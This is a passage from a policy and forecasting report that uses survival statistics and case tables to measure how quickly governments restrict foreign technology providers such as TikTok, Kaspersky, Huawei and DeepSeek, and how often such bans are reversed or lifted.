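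The slowest cases are often still open. An open case is *right-censored*, meaning that only its minimum waiting time is known. If a government warned about a supplier 27 months ago and has issued no binding rule since, the wait is longer than 27 months.

The twelve cases below include five of these. Each time runs until the first restriction that names the provider and either covers all civilian agencies of the central government or limits the private market. A plus sign marks a case that was undecided when last checked.

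| Government and provider | First official warning | First broad restriction | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Kaspersky | May 2017 | September 2017 | 4 |
| Netherlands, TikTok | November 2022 | March 2023 | 4 |
| United States, TikTok | December 2019 | August 2020 | 8 |
| United States, Acronis | September 2025 | October 2026 | 13 |
| United States, DeepSeek | January 2025 | October 2026 | 21 |
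| United States, TP-Link | August 2024 | None by November 2026 | 27+ |
| United States, Temu | April 2023 | None by December 2025 | 32+ |
| Germany, Kaspersky | March 2022 | None by December 2025 | 45+ |
| India, Zoom | April 2020 | None by December 2025 | 68+ |
| United States, Huawei | October 2012 | August 2018 | 70 |
| United States, FaceApp | December 2019 | None by December 2025 | 72+ |
| United States, DJI | August 2017 | December 2025 | 100 |

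The US periods for TikTok and DeepSeek start when the Navy told its personnel not to use them. Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) confirms when the order against DeepSeek became public. The Acronis period starts when the government published the intelligence agencies' order and ends 13 months later with the order described in Federal News Network's *DHS bans Swiss cyber firm from federal systems* (2026). This covers only the public part of the process. *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials had examined the company under several administrations.

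The standard way to use open cases is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all event times up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated share of cases still unrestricted *t* months after the warning. At each time a restriction occurred, *d* is the number of cases restricted and *n* is the number still waiting just before.

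| Months since warning | Still waiting (*n*) | Restricted (*d*) | 1 − *d*/*n* | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 10/12 | 83% |
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 75% |
| 13 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 67% |
| 21 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 58% |
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Seven cases still had no binding rule after month 21. Four of them drop out of the count before month 70 because their outcomes after their last check are not yet known. This doesn't lower S(t), but it reduces *n* to three, so the restriction on Huawei at month 70 has a large effect on S(t).

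The median wait is 70 months, the first time at which S(t) is 50% or less. The seven completed cases alone have a median of 13 months, so ignoring the open cases would make governments look more than five times as fast.

The estimated median of 70 months is very uncertain. A common 95% confidence interval, based on Greenwood's formula for the standard error, starts at 13 months and has no upper limit. Another common version starts at 4 months. If the United States had restricted TP-Link by name in November 2026, that one decision would have lowered the median to 27 months, because S(t) would have fallen to exactly 50% at month 27.

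The chance of a restriction within two years is easier to estimate, because every case in the table was either restricted by then or still under observation. Five of the twelve providers, or 42%, faced a restriction within two years (95% interval roughly 14% to 70%).

The table also suggests that the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a restriction arrives if it has not arrived yet, falls as a warning ages. In the first two years after a warning, the twelve cases produced five restrictions over a combined 218 months of waiting, or about 0.28 per year of waiting. After that, they produced two over 246 months, or about 0.10 per year. The rate could fall even if no single government loses interest, because governments may deal with the easy cases first, leaving mostly difficult or unimportant ones after two years.

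None of these figures is a base rate for official warnings in general. Most of the seven restricted cases were chosen because they are famous, and the other five cases come from a list of providers that escaped a national ban. Nine of the twelve cases are American. A search that began with warnings would probably give a longer median, or no median at all if fewer than half of all warnings ever lead to a broad restriction. The drop to 0% at month 100 happens only because DJI had the longest wait in the table, and does not mean that every supplier is eventually banned.

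The Kaplan-Meier estimate also assumes that cases still open have the same chance of ending in a binding rule as other cases that had gone as long without one. FaceApp's chance may be lower, because public interest in it faded long ago. When a government formally closes a case, as Germany did after examining Xiaomi's phones, the researcher should record a separate outcome instead of treating the case as still open.

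### Where the time goes

The time between a warning and a product's disappearance has four parts. The table breaks down five restrictions:

| Restriction | Warning to decision | Decision to publication | Publication to effect | Effect to actual removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive against Kaspersky, 2017 (levels 2 and 3) | 4 months | Same day | 3 months until removal had to begin | Probably under 6 months |
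| US intelligence order against Acronis, 2025 (level 3) | Not public | At least 2 months | In force before publication | Not public |
| US ban on Kaspersky sales, 2024 (level 5) | 85 months | 6 days | 1 month for new sales, 3 months for updates | Not required |
| US limits on new DJI models, 2025 (level 5) | 100 months | 1 day | Immediate | Not required |
| British ban on Huawei 5G equipment, 2020 (level 5) | About 7 years | Same day | 5 months for new purchases | 7 years, until the end of 2027 |

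The British wait runs from June 2013, when a parliamentary committee published a report on Huawei's role in the country's telecoms networks.

For both restrictions on private sales, the longest stage was from warning to decision. The decision to ban Kaspersky's sales took seven years, but the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it only six days after the commerce secretary signed it. Every stage of a device ban can be short. Canada's government announced its order against Kaspersky the day it took effect, without having given any earlier public warning.

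The government can keep an order under the 2018 supply-chain Act secret for months, a delay that the other instruments mostly lack. The Acronis order was in force for 66 days before anyone outside government could read it. Reuters reported that the Department of Homeland Security likewise took until October 2026 to release a July memo telling agencies to monitor their traffic for risks from DeepSeek. A forecast of when an order will be published should therefore allow two or three months more than a forecast of when it will be signed.

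Removal takes longest for network equipment because operators must replace hardware on thousands of masts. Restrictions on sales often don't require removal. The 2024 ban on Kaspersky's sales let existing users keep the software without penalty, though anyone who actively helped the company make prohibited sales could face prosecution (Morrison Foerster, *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS "Final Determination" Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*). In September 2024 Kaspersky replaced its program on many American customers' computers with another company's antivirus software. Unlike a maker of telephone masts, a provider that can update its product remotely can also remove it remotely.

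Nearly all of the uncertainty about a nationwide block is about whether and when a government will order it. India blocked 59 Chinese apps within days of announcing the order. A business that relies on a hosted service will probably have little notice between the decision and the loss of access.

### Whether shocks explain speed

India's order came two weeks after a deadly border clash, while American limits on Huawei and DJI took years and had no single crisis behind them. This suggests that governments act fast after a violent or political shock, but the comparison includes only cases that ended in restrictions and leaves out shocks that no restriction followed.

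The table below instead starts from six shocks, which give eight cases, and shows for each case whether a new national restriction named the provider within a year.

| Shock | Government and provider | Named restriction within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | United States, Kaspersky | Yes, 8 months after the official assessment of January 2017 |
| India–China border confrontation, 2017 | India, Chinese apps such as UC Browser | Only an instruction to troops |
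| India–China border clash, June 2020 | India, TikTok | Yes, after two weeks |
| The same clash | India, Huawei | No open ban |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | United States, Kaspersky | Only a limit on telecoms subsidies, after one month |
| The same invasion | Germany, Kaspersky | Only an official warning |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, February 2023 | United States, DJI | None that names DJI |
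| Chinese hacking of US phone companies, revealed in late 2024 | United States, TP-Link | None |

Two of the eight cases ended in a broad restriction within a year. These cases are also hand-picked, so 25% is not a usable base rate, but they do show that a shock does not reliably lead to a ban.

Later accounts can also overstate the effect of a shock. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Justice Department asked for the American review of Kaspersky in August 2021, six months before the invasion of Ukraine, although Thubron writes that the invasion led to the investigation. The war may have sped up the review, since the subpoena came three months after the invasion, but the decision still took another two years.

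Governments have also acted quickly without a shock. The Dutch government turned its advice on TikTok into an order in four months, while many governments were copying one another. The US Army stopped using DJI drones without a public crisis.

Replacement costs and existing legal powers seem to explain more of the difference. In 2020 India could use an existing emergency procedure against apps with free substitutes, but it moved far more slowly against Huawei's costly network equipment. When the US Department of Homeland Security acted against Kaspersky, it already had the power to issue directives, and federal agencies had little Kaspersky software to replace. A shock probably raises the chance of a fast ban most when the government already has the power to act and the product is cheap to replace.

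A fair test would record shocks before anyone knows what followed. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. They reportedly used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A researcher could, for example, record these breaches now and check in October 2027 whether South Korea had imposed any new restriction on DeepSeek.

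## Restrictions blocked in court, left unenforced or traded away

A government can announce a ban, set a date for it and still never apply it. In September 2020 a judge stopped the American ban on the messaging app WeChat hours before it was due to start. The American TikTok ban took effect in January 2025, but the government declined to enforce it for a year.

### TikTok in the United States, 2020–2026

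President Trump issued two orders against TikTok in August 2020. The first, on 6 August, used emergency economic powers to forbid dealings with ByteDance that the Commerce Department would later specify. The second, on 14 August, used foreign-investment law to give ByteDance 90 days to sell everything it used to run TikTok in the United States, along with its American users' data.

Courts blocked the first order before it could affect anyone. The Commerce Department planned to stop new downloads of TikTok in September and cut the app off from American hosting services in November. A federal judge in Washington blocked the download ban on 27 September. A court in Pennsylvania blocked the wider prohibitions in October, in a case brought by TikTok video creators, and the Washington judge did the same in December. The US Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts that both courts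 found the government had exceeded its powers under the emergency law. That law does not let a president restrict the exchange of "informational materials", and people use TikTok to exchange videos.

No court blocked the order to sell, but ByteDance did not carry it out. The government extended the deadline twice, finally to 4 December 2020, and then let it pass. In February 2021 an appeals court paused ByteDance's lawsuit so that the new Biden administration could review the matter and negotiate safeguards that did not require a sale. The talks lasted through 2021 and 2022. Officials then decided that ByteDance's proposal did not reduce the risk enough, but the order remained in place, unenforced, for years.

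In June 2021, President Biden revoked the order of 6 August, the WeChat order and a January 2021 order against eight other Chinese apps, including the payment service Alipay. The Commerce Department had never implemented the January order.

In December 2022 Congress told the executive branch to remove TikTok from federal devices, and the White House budget office issued instructions two months later. A June 2023 contracting rule extended the ban to equipment that contractors use for government work.

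US state restrictions had mixed results in court. Montana's law of May 2023 would have fined app stores and TikTok $10,000 a day for offering the app in the state. A federal judge blocked it on 30 November, a month before it was due to take effect, finding that it probably violated free speech and intruded on the federal government's control of foreign affairs. Less than two weeks later, another federal judge upheld Texas's ban on TikTok on state devices, rejecting a challenge from researchers at public universities. Unlike Montana's law, which restricted private use, the Texas ban applied to the state's own equipment.

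The federal law of April 2024 went much further than the device ban. It prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". The president had to determine that a sale passed two tests:

1. A foreign adversary would no longer control the app. Under the law, a foreign stake below 20% does not by itself amount to control.
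2. The American business would have no "operational relationship" with its former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was making progress. The law also lets the president designate other apps controlled by a foreign adversary that have more than a million monthly users and let them create, share and view content.

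The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Nobody disputed that ByteDance could not realistically sell within 270 days, so the justices treated the law as an effective ban and assumed that free-speech protections applied. They used a moderately strict test because the law was aimed at foreign control rather than at what people said on TikTok. Preventing China from collecting data on 170 million Americans was a sufficient reason under that test. The court called its decision narrow and pointed to TikTok's scale, so the ruling gives only limited support for banning a smaller service.

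### A year without enforcement

TikTok shut itself down in the United States on the evening of 18 January, although the outgoing Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to Trump. It came back the next day after Trump promised to delay the ban. Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores until 13 February, so new users could not install it for nearly four weeks. The law caused no other loss of access.

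On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law until 5 April. Four more orders extended the delay to 19 June, 17 September, 16 December and then late January 2026. The law allowed one extension, which would have run out in April 2025 even if Trump had used it.

Companies that served TikTok during this time could in theory be fined up to $5,000 per user, according to the journalist Charlie Savage, which comes to $850 billion for 170 million users. To reassure them, the attorney general sent letters to Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others. The letter to Apple said that the company had broken no law and that the Department of Justice was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, argued that this amounted to a presidential power to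 set aside laws on foreign affairs whenever they were inconvenient.

The effect of a ban enforced through intermediaries depends heavily on how their lawyers judge the legal risk. Apple and Google removed TikTok when the law took effect, even though the president-elect had promised not to enforce it, and restored the app after receiving written assurances. Forecasts of whether users will lose access should therefore consider such assurances as well as the text of the law.

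### The sale and its terms

Trump (2025), in *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, approved a plan for a sale on 25 September, and the parties completed it on 22 January 2026. A new American joint venture now runs the app. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act to the TikTok* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, the main terms are:

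| Issue | Terms |
|---|---|
| Ownership | ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi, together hold 45% |
| Board | A majority of the directors are American |
| Algorithm | The joint venture retrains, tests and updates it using American users' data |
| User data | Oracle stores the data in the United States, and ByteDance staff outside the venture may not access it directly |
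| Checks | Outside American experts audit the venture's privacy and security programme |

ByteDance kept a role in TikTok's American business. In September 2025, Reuters' sources said it would keep TikTok's US business operations but give up control of data, content and the algorithm, according to a report carried by Hiru News. Two shareholders in rival technology companies sued in March 2026, and the main issue in their lawsuit is whether this arrangement satisfies the second legal test. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they allege that ByteDance can still take data from Americans and push propaganda to them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, they also say that the American and global businesses share software, AI models and staff.

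The government replied that the plaintiffs had sued too late and that shareholders cannot sue over this kind of loss. In July 2026 the appeals court left those objections to the judges who will hear the full case, and the court had not ruled by mid-November. It could dismiss the suit without deciding whether the sale met the law's terms.

The government also lifted the ban on federal devices. Its lawyers had advised in February and March that the ban would no longer apply if the new venture had removed the original risks, and the White House then told staff they could download the app. The public learned the reasoning only in July. On 10 August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought 2026), a memo from the White House budget director, withdrew the instructions to agencies. The memo does not mention the contracting rule of June 2023, though that rule defines the banned app in the same words as the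 law.

Congress has not repealed the device law, which covers TikTok and any successor from ByteDance "or an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". The Office of Legal Counsel read "owned" as meaning a controlling stake, so ByteDance's 19.9% share did not count. It acknowledged the counterargument that Congress wrote an exception for a sale into the 2024 law but not into the device law. Its account of the new safeguards relies on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel. Masnick, Bode and colleagues argue in *tiktok ban*, a series of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, that the app is still banned on a plain reading of the device law.

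The opinion applies only to federal devices, and it lets individual agencies keep their own bans. State device bans depend on the wording of each state's rule.

### WeChat, ZTE and Xiaomi

The WeChat ban failed on different grounds from the TikTok ban. A group of American users, rather than WeChat's Chinese owner Tencent, brought the case. They argued that many Chinese Americans had no other practical way to talk to their families and communities. On 19 September 2020 a federal judge in California found that the ban raised serious free-speech questions. She noted that the government had offered little evidence that a complete ban would solve its security concerns, and that it could have barred the app from government devices instead. An appeals court refused to let the ban start while the case continued, and Biden revoked the ban in June 2021.

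In 2017 ZTE admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea. On 15 April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from exporting to ZTE for seven years, because the company had lied about punishing the employees responsible. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks.

On 13 May President Trump wrote publicly that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business, and the next day he linked the case to the wider trade talks. Under a settlement in June, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States for ten years. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days.

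The Senate voted to restore the ban on supplying ZTE, but negotiators dropped that provision from the final defence law. The same law banned federal purchases of Huawei and ZTE equipment, and that ban is still in force. Trump could lift the supply ban as part of a deal because his own administration had ordered it, but removing the purchasing ban would have required Congress.

The US restriction on Xiaomi affected investors, not people who bought its phones. On 14 January 2021, in the last week of Trump's first term, the Defense Department put the company on a list of Chinese military companies, which would have barred Americans from buying its shares from mid-March. On 12 March a federal judge blocked the measure because the department had misread the legal definition of such a company and had too little evidence. The department had relied largely on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial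 intelligence and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. The Biden administration chose not to contest the ruling and agreed in May to remove the company from the list.

### Canada's order to close TikTok's offices

On 6 November 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) ordered TikTok to close its Canadian business after a national security review, but left Canadians free to use the app. TikTok challenged the order a month later. On 19 January 2026 the government told the Federal Court that both sides wanted the order set aside, and the court agreed two days later, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Federal government asked court to set aside Ottawa’s shutdown order for TikTok* (2026).

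Some early reports suggested that the court had overturned the order, but Geist (2026), in *Canadian TikTok Ban Called Off as the Government Hits the Digital Policy*, pointed out that the judge had never examined the substance of the case. The Digital Policy Alert database labels both November 2024 and January 2026 "in force" in its timeline of the dispute, although the order ended in January 2026. A researcher who used only the status label could record the closure order as still standing.

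A new review ended on 9 March 2026, and the government let TikTok stay on binding conditions. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (2026), the company must add security controls on access to Canadians' data, strengthen protections for minors and accept an independent monitor. It also promised to keep a physical presence in the country and invest in Canadian culture. Because the conditions are new legal obligations, the government replaced a severe restriction with a milder one, although Engadget's *TikTok can continue its operations in Canada after agreeing to enhanced security* called the decision a "complete 180".

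The evidence on why Canada changed course is mixed. Geist thinks the original order was meant to accompany an American ban and lost its purpose when the new US administration kept TikTok running. Canada's prime minister had also changed, but Mark Carney's government had been in office for ten months before it gave up the order. Trade fits the timing better, because Carney and Xi announced an agreement to lower tariffs on 16 January, three days before the government's letter to the court. But the timing alone can't show that TikTok was part of the deal.

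Canada has not abandoned closure orders in general. *National security decisions*, the public list kept by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also includes orders against the technology companies Bluvec and Pegauni in May 2024 and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision in June 2025. It records a change of decision only for TikTok.

### What decided each case

Several pressures operated in most of these cases. The table names the one that best explains why the restriction ended when it did:

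| Measure | Deciding cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, order of 6 August 2020 | Courts | Judges blocked it months before Biden took office |
| TikTok, order to sell, 14 August 2020 | Change of government | The appeals court paused the case for the new administration's review |
| WeChat, 2020 | Courts | The judge acted hours before the ban was due to start |
| Eight Chinese apps, January 2021 | Change of government | Biden revoked the order before the Commerce Department had applied it |
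| Montana's TikTok law, 2023 | Courts | The judge blocked it a month before its start date |
| TikTok sale law, 2024 | Change of government | Trump suspended enforcement on his first day |
| TikTok on federal devices, 2022 | Structural remedy | The government's lawyers relied on the new ownership and safeguards |
| ZTE, 2018 | Trade bargaining | Trump publicly tied the case to talks with Xi |
| Xiaomi, 2021 | Courts | The judge found the evidence inadequate, and the government then settled |
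| TikTok's Canadian offices, 2024 | Unclear, perhaps trade bargaining | The government withdrew the order three days after a tariff agreement |

The American case in the second row is the least certain. The Trump administration had already let its own deadline pass in December 2020, so the change of government explains why the order stayed dormant better than it explains why nobody enforced it at first.

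Trade also affected the TikTok sale. In March 2025 Trump suggested that he might cut tariffs on China in return for a deal, and negotiators agreed on an outline during trade talks in Madrid that September. China had leverage because its export rules let it block the sale of the algorithm. But Trump had stopped enforcing the ban before any of these talks, so trade helps explain the terms of the sale but not that decision. Trade bargaining can also prevent new restrictions, as it reportedly did when Washington held back an Entity List entry for DeepSeek.

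User pressure mattered but does not appear to have been a deciding cause. Users brought the WeChat case and one of the TikTok cases, and Trump's order approving the sale mentions 170 million American users and the businesses that rely on them. But TikTok was already that popular when Congress passed the sale law by large majorities, so popularity alone can't explain the reversal. Popularity probably makes a reversal easier for a leader who already wants one.

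All four court victories came before the measure took effect. Judges ruled within about two months of the WeChat, TikTok and Xiaomi measures and within seven months of Montana's law. If a court blocks a ban on a company's supplier, it will therefore probably do so before the ban takes effect. Once a ban has survived its first court challenge and taken effect, a reversal is more likely to come from politicians than from a court.

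### How often restrictions were reversed

All ten measures in the table above ended or lost their force, so a reversal rate has to come from a count that includes measures that survived. Thirteen prominent American measures named a foreign provider and either covered all civilian federal agencies or limited the private market:

| Legal footing | Measures | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress that names the provider | Federal use of Kaspersky (2017), federal purchases from Huawei and ZTE (2018), TikTok on federal devices (2022), TikTok sale law (2024) | 2 of 4 |
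| The president's own order | Two against TikTok (2020), WeChat (2020), eight Chinese apps (2021) | 4 of 4 |
| Agency decision under an established procedure | New Huawei and ZTE equipment (2022), Kaspersky sales (2024), new DJI models (2025), DeepSeek (2026), Acronis (2026) | 0 of 5 |

This count leaves out the export ban on ZTE, the investment ban on Xiaomi, Montana's state law and Canada's closure order because the coding rules cover only national restrictions on use, sale or purchase. It treats the 2017 directive against Kaspersky and the law that followed as one measure.

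Six of the thirteen measures were reversed, or 46%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 71%. The true uncertainty is larger, because four of the six reversals concern TikTok and Biden revoked three of the orders on the same day. Three of the seven surviving measures are less than a year old. Among the ten measures at least two years old, the reversal rate is 60%.

Statutes survived better than executive orders in court, but only slightly better overall. No court blocked any of the four federal statutes, and Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok all sued and lost. Judges have less reason to object when Congress has clearly authorised a measure. But the executive branch still has to enforce a statute, and the TikTok sale law shows that a president can leave one unenforced for a year. A new interpretation of one word made the device law ineffective.

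Four of the nine executive measures were reversed, close to the rate for statutes, but this combined rate hides the difference between presidents' orders and agency decisions. The presidents' orders in 2020 and 2021 came quickly, before officials had assembled much of a case. The ban on Kaspersky sales rests on the same emergency-powers law as the 2020 TikTok order, but it followed a long investigation. Careful procedure probably made the agency decisions more durable, though the five decisions are too few and too recent to establish this.

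The type of product may matter even more than the legal footing. Eight of the thirteen measures limited the private market. Of those eight, the five against consumer apps were all reversed, while the three against network equipment, antivirus software and drones still stand. Restricting apps that carry messages and videos raises free-speech objections that restricting drones does not, and millions of users can join the opposition.

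Limits on the government's own purchases and devices were the most durable. Of the five, only the TikTok device ban was reversed, and that came after the app's owner had changed. The purchasing bans on Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE have survived two changes of president. A supplier has no general right to sell to the government, few people outside government notice the loss, and a president gains little by lifting the ban. For a new procurement exclusion, a forecaster should start with a reversal rate well below 46%.

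### When a ban ends in a sale

A forced sale can mean that a restriction succeeded. In 2019 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States required the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr, and in 2020 Kunlun sold it to American-led investors. Users kept the app, and the government got the change of owner it wanted. Counting this sale as a reversal would treat full compliance as a policy failure.

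The best rule is to record a restriction as fulfilled, not reversed, if the sale meets the restriction's original terms and the government had not already stopped enforcing it. If officials weakened the terms to make a sale possible, the original restriction was reversed and a milder one replaced it.

The TikTok sale law fails this test even if the sale met its terms. New downloads resumed on 13 February 2025, so under the 180-day rule for unenforced bans, the law counts as reversed from 12 August, five months before the sale. The 2020 order to sell also fails, because it required ByteDance to give up all its interests in the American app, and Trump had to rewrite it in September 2025 to allow the new arrangement.

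The device ban is harder to classify. The government withdrew its instructions but left the law in place, which counts as a reversal under the rules. Under the new reading of "owned", however, the ban arguably still applies to ByteDance's products, and TikTok is no longer one of them. Coding both the device ban and the sale law as fulfilled lowers the reversal rate from six of thirteen to four of thirteen, or 31%, so a forecaster would do well to publish both figures.

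A question about a future ban should also specify whether it concerns access, enforcement or ownership. In 2025 a forecaster could have correctly predicted that the TikTok ban would take effect, that existing users would lose access for less than a day, that no company would pay a fine, and that ByteDance would have to give up control. Someone planning a business around the app mainly needed the prediction about access.

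## How long national blocks last and why they are lifted

American restrictions on consumer apps mostly ended in court or after a change of president. Other governments more often block a foreign platform because of what people post on it or because its owner has disobeyed an order. The owner can then often end the block by meeting some of the government's demands. But blocks meant to move people to a domestic platform have rarely ended.

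### Eighteen blocks of foreign platforms

The table lists 18 blocks in 15 rows because Pakistan's four TikTok bans share one row. Telegram is a messaging app run from Dubai by its Russian-born founder, Pavel Durov. X was formerly Twitter.

| Government and service | Start | End | Official reason | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Facebook | July 2009 | Still in force | None given, but riots in Xinjiang came just before | None stated |
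| Turkey, Wikipedia | April 2017 | January 2020 (33 months) | Articles linking the state to jihadist groups in Syria | Removal of the articles |
| Russia, Telegram | April 2018 | June 2020 (26 months) | Refusal to hand over encryption keys | The keys |
| Iran, Telegram | May 2018 | Still in force | National security, after protests organised on the app | No clear condition |
| Indonesia, TikTok | July 2018 | July 2018 (8 days) | Pornography and blasphemy | A guarantee of clean content |
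| India, TikTok (app stores only) | April 2019 | April 2019 (3 weeks) | Pornography and risks to children | Safeguards against obscene videos |
| Pakistan, TikTok (four bans) | October 2020; March, June and July 2021 | After 10 days, 3 weeks, 3 days and 4 months | "Immoral" content | Stricter moderation |
| Nigeria, Twitter | June 2021 | January 2022 (7 months) | Use of the platform to undermine the state | Local registration, a representative and taxes |
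| Russia, Facebook | March 2022 | Still in force | Limits on Russian state media | Obedience to Russian law |
| Nepal, TikTok | November 2023 | August 2024 (9 months) | Harm to social harmony | Help in identifying criminal misuse |
| Brazil, X | August 2024 | October 2024 (39 days) | Defiance of court orders | Blocked accounts, paid fines and a legal representative |
| Albania, TikTok | March 2025 | February 2026 (11 months) | Violence among young people | Content filters |
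| Vietnam, Telegram | May 2025 | Still in force | Illegal channels and ignored notices | Removal of illegal content |
| Nepal, 26 platforms | September 2025 | September 2025 (4 days) | Failure to register | Registration |
| Russia, Telegram | February 2026 | Still restricted in late July 2026 | Failure to obey Russian law | Obedience to Russian law |

Most of these blocks ended within a year:

| Outcome | Blocks | Share of 18 |
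|---|---|---|
| Lifted within a month | 6 | 33% |
| Lifted within a year, including the first month | 11 | 61% |
| Lifted after more than a year | 2 | 11% |
| Not lifted | 5 | 28% |

Russia's current restriction on Telegram is less than a year old. Kaplan-Meier estimates, which account for such ongoing cases, are that 63% of blocks are lifted within a year and that the median block lasts about seven months. Blocks that last beyond a year tend to persist. Of the six that have, only two have ended, after 26 and 33 months.

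These shares depend heavily on which blocks a researcher includes. Counting Pakistan once, by its longest ban, would cut the share lifted within a month from 33% to 20%. Authorities in 16 countries had restricted Telegram by July 2026, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026), and some of those blocks lasted only days. Adding five short Telegram blocks (Iran in January 2018, Brazil in 2022 and 2023, Iraq in 2023 and India in 2026) would raise the share lifted within a month to 11 of 23, or 48%. But China also blocks X, YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp, and adding those four to the original 18 would raise the share not lifted from 28% to 41%. Blocks with the same motive will tell a forecaster more than any overall average.

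### What ended the blocks

| Main reason the block ended | Blocks |
|---|---|
| The provider made concessions | Indonesia, Pakistan (October 2020, March 2021 and July 2021), Nigeria, Nepal (TikTok), Brazil, Albania |
| A court ruled against the block or withdrew its own order | Turkey, India, Pakistan (June 2021) |
| Public unrest | Nepal (26 platforms) |
| Failed enforcement | Russia (Telegram, 2018) |

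Concessions ended eight of the 13 blocks, and some were small. In Indonesia, TikTok promised to hire 20 people to censor its content, and the government lifted the block eight days after imposing it. X gave up more in Brazil. It had closed its Brazilian office rather than obey Supreme Court orders to block certain accounts, and Justice Alexandre de Moraes then blocked the whole platform. X blocked the accounts, named a legal representative and paid about 28.6 million reais (roughly $5 million) in fines. The court had told X exactly what to do, which probably helps explain why the dispute took only 39 days to settle.

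A platform's concession does not prevent another block. Pakistan's regulator accepted TikTok's promises of stricter moderation in October 2020 and April 2021 but banned the app again after each. Pakistanis had no access to TikTok for about 156 of the 406 days (38%) between the start of the first ban and the end of the fourth. A business there needed to know the total time without access as well as the length of each ban.

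Iraq is following a similar pattern. In August 2023 it lifted a week-old block on Telegram after the company removed offending channels. Moskva 24's *Мессенджер Telegram заблокировали в Ираке* (2026) reports that Iraq blocked the app again on 16 November 2026 and gave the company 30 days, until 16 December, to correct violations. Kommersant's *Дуров сообщил о второй за год блокировке Telegram в Ираке* (2026) reports that Durov called this the country's second block within a year, which makes it at least the third since 2023.

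Courts outside the United States were slower than American courts, where every successful challenge to a ban came before the ban took effect. Turkey had blocked Wikipedia for more than two and a half years when its Constitutional Court found the block unlawful. A West African regional court ruled against Nigeria's Twitter ban in July 2022, six months after the government had lifted it. Courts in India and Pakistan ruled quickly, but they were reconsidering bans that courts had ordered.

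Nepal's block of September 2025 ended because of unrest. The government cut off 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, for failing to register. TikTok, which had negotiated an end to its own ban a year earlier, had registered and stayed online. On 8 September young people protested against the block and against corruption, and at least 19 died when police opened fire. The government restored access that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Nepal had kept TikTok blocked for nine months despite street protests, so the government probably gave way in 2025 because the block was wider and protesters had died.

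### Albania and TikTok

Prime Minister Edi Rama announced Albania's TikTok ban in December 2024, after a 14-year-old died in a fight that authorities linked to an argument on social media. TikTok said the clash had not started on its platform. When the block began in March 2025, the education minister said it would last 12 months, and Rama already described "a very positive dialogue" with the company, according to Fortune (2025). *Albania Reopens TikTok After One-Year Ban*, from Albanian Daily News, reports that Rama said TikTok could return once it agreed to introduce content filters.

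Albania's government lifted its TikTok block in early February 2026 and credited the platform's new "safety mechanisms". The timing also fits a legal explanation, because the Constitutional Court was due to hear a challenge from the country's journalists on 5 February (BSS, *Albania lifts TikTok ban*, 2026). The cabinet repealed the block on 3 February according to SafeJournalists Network's *Albania Unblocks TikTok*, or on 4 February according to Albanian Daily News.

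On 11 March, after the block had ended, Albania's Constitutional Court found that it had violated freedom of expression and of the press. The court said the government had not "convincingly proven" that blocking the whole platform was the only effective measure, ThePrint reported. The court also objected that the cabinet had itself created the essential elements of the restriction, although the constitution allows such restrictions "only by law", according to the court's *Periodical Newsletter of the Constitutional Court Decisions March April 2026* (2026). Another block would now probably need an act of parliament.

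Albanians may have regained access well before February 2026. Many were already using TikTok without a virtual private network (VPN) in June 2025. If that continued for 180 days, the reversal would date to December 2025 at the latest under the seventh coding rule, and the block would have lasted about nine months instead of 11.

When a government announces an end date for a block, that date is a better starting estimate than the average length of other countries' blocks. Albania lifted its 12-month ban about a month early. CNews' *Telegram снова появился в Google Play в Индии после временной блокировки* (2026) reports that India restricted Telegram from 16 to 22 June 2026 over an alleged leak of exam answers, and that the app was working again on 23 June.

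### Russia's failed block of Telegram

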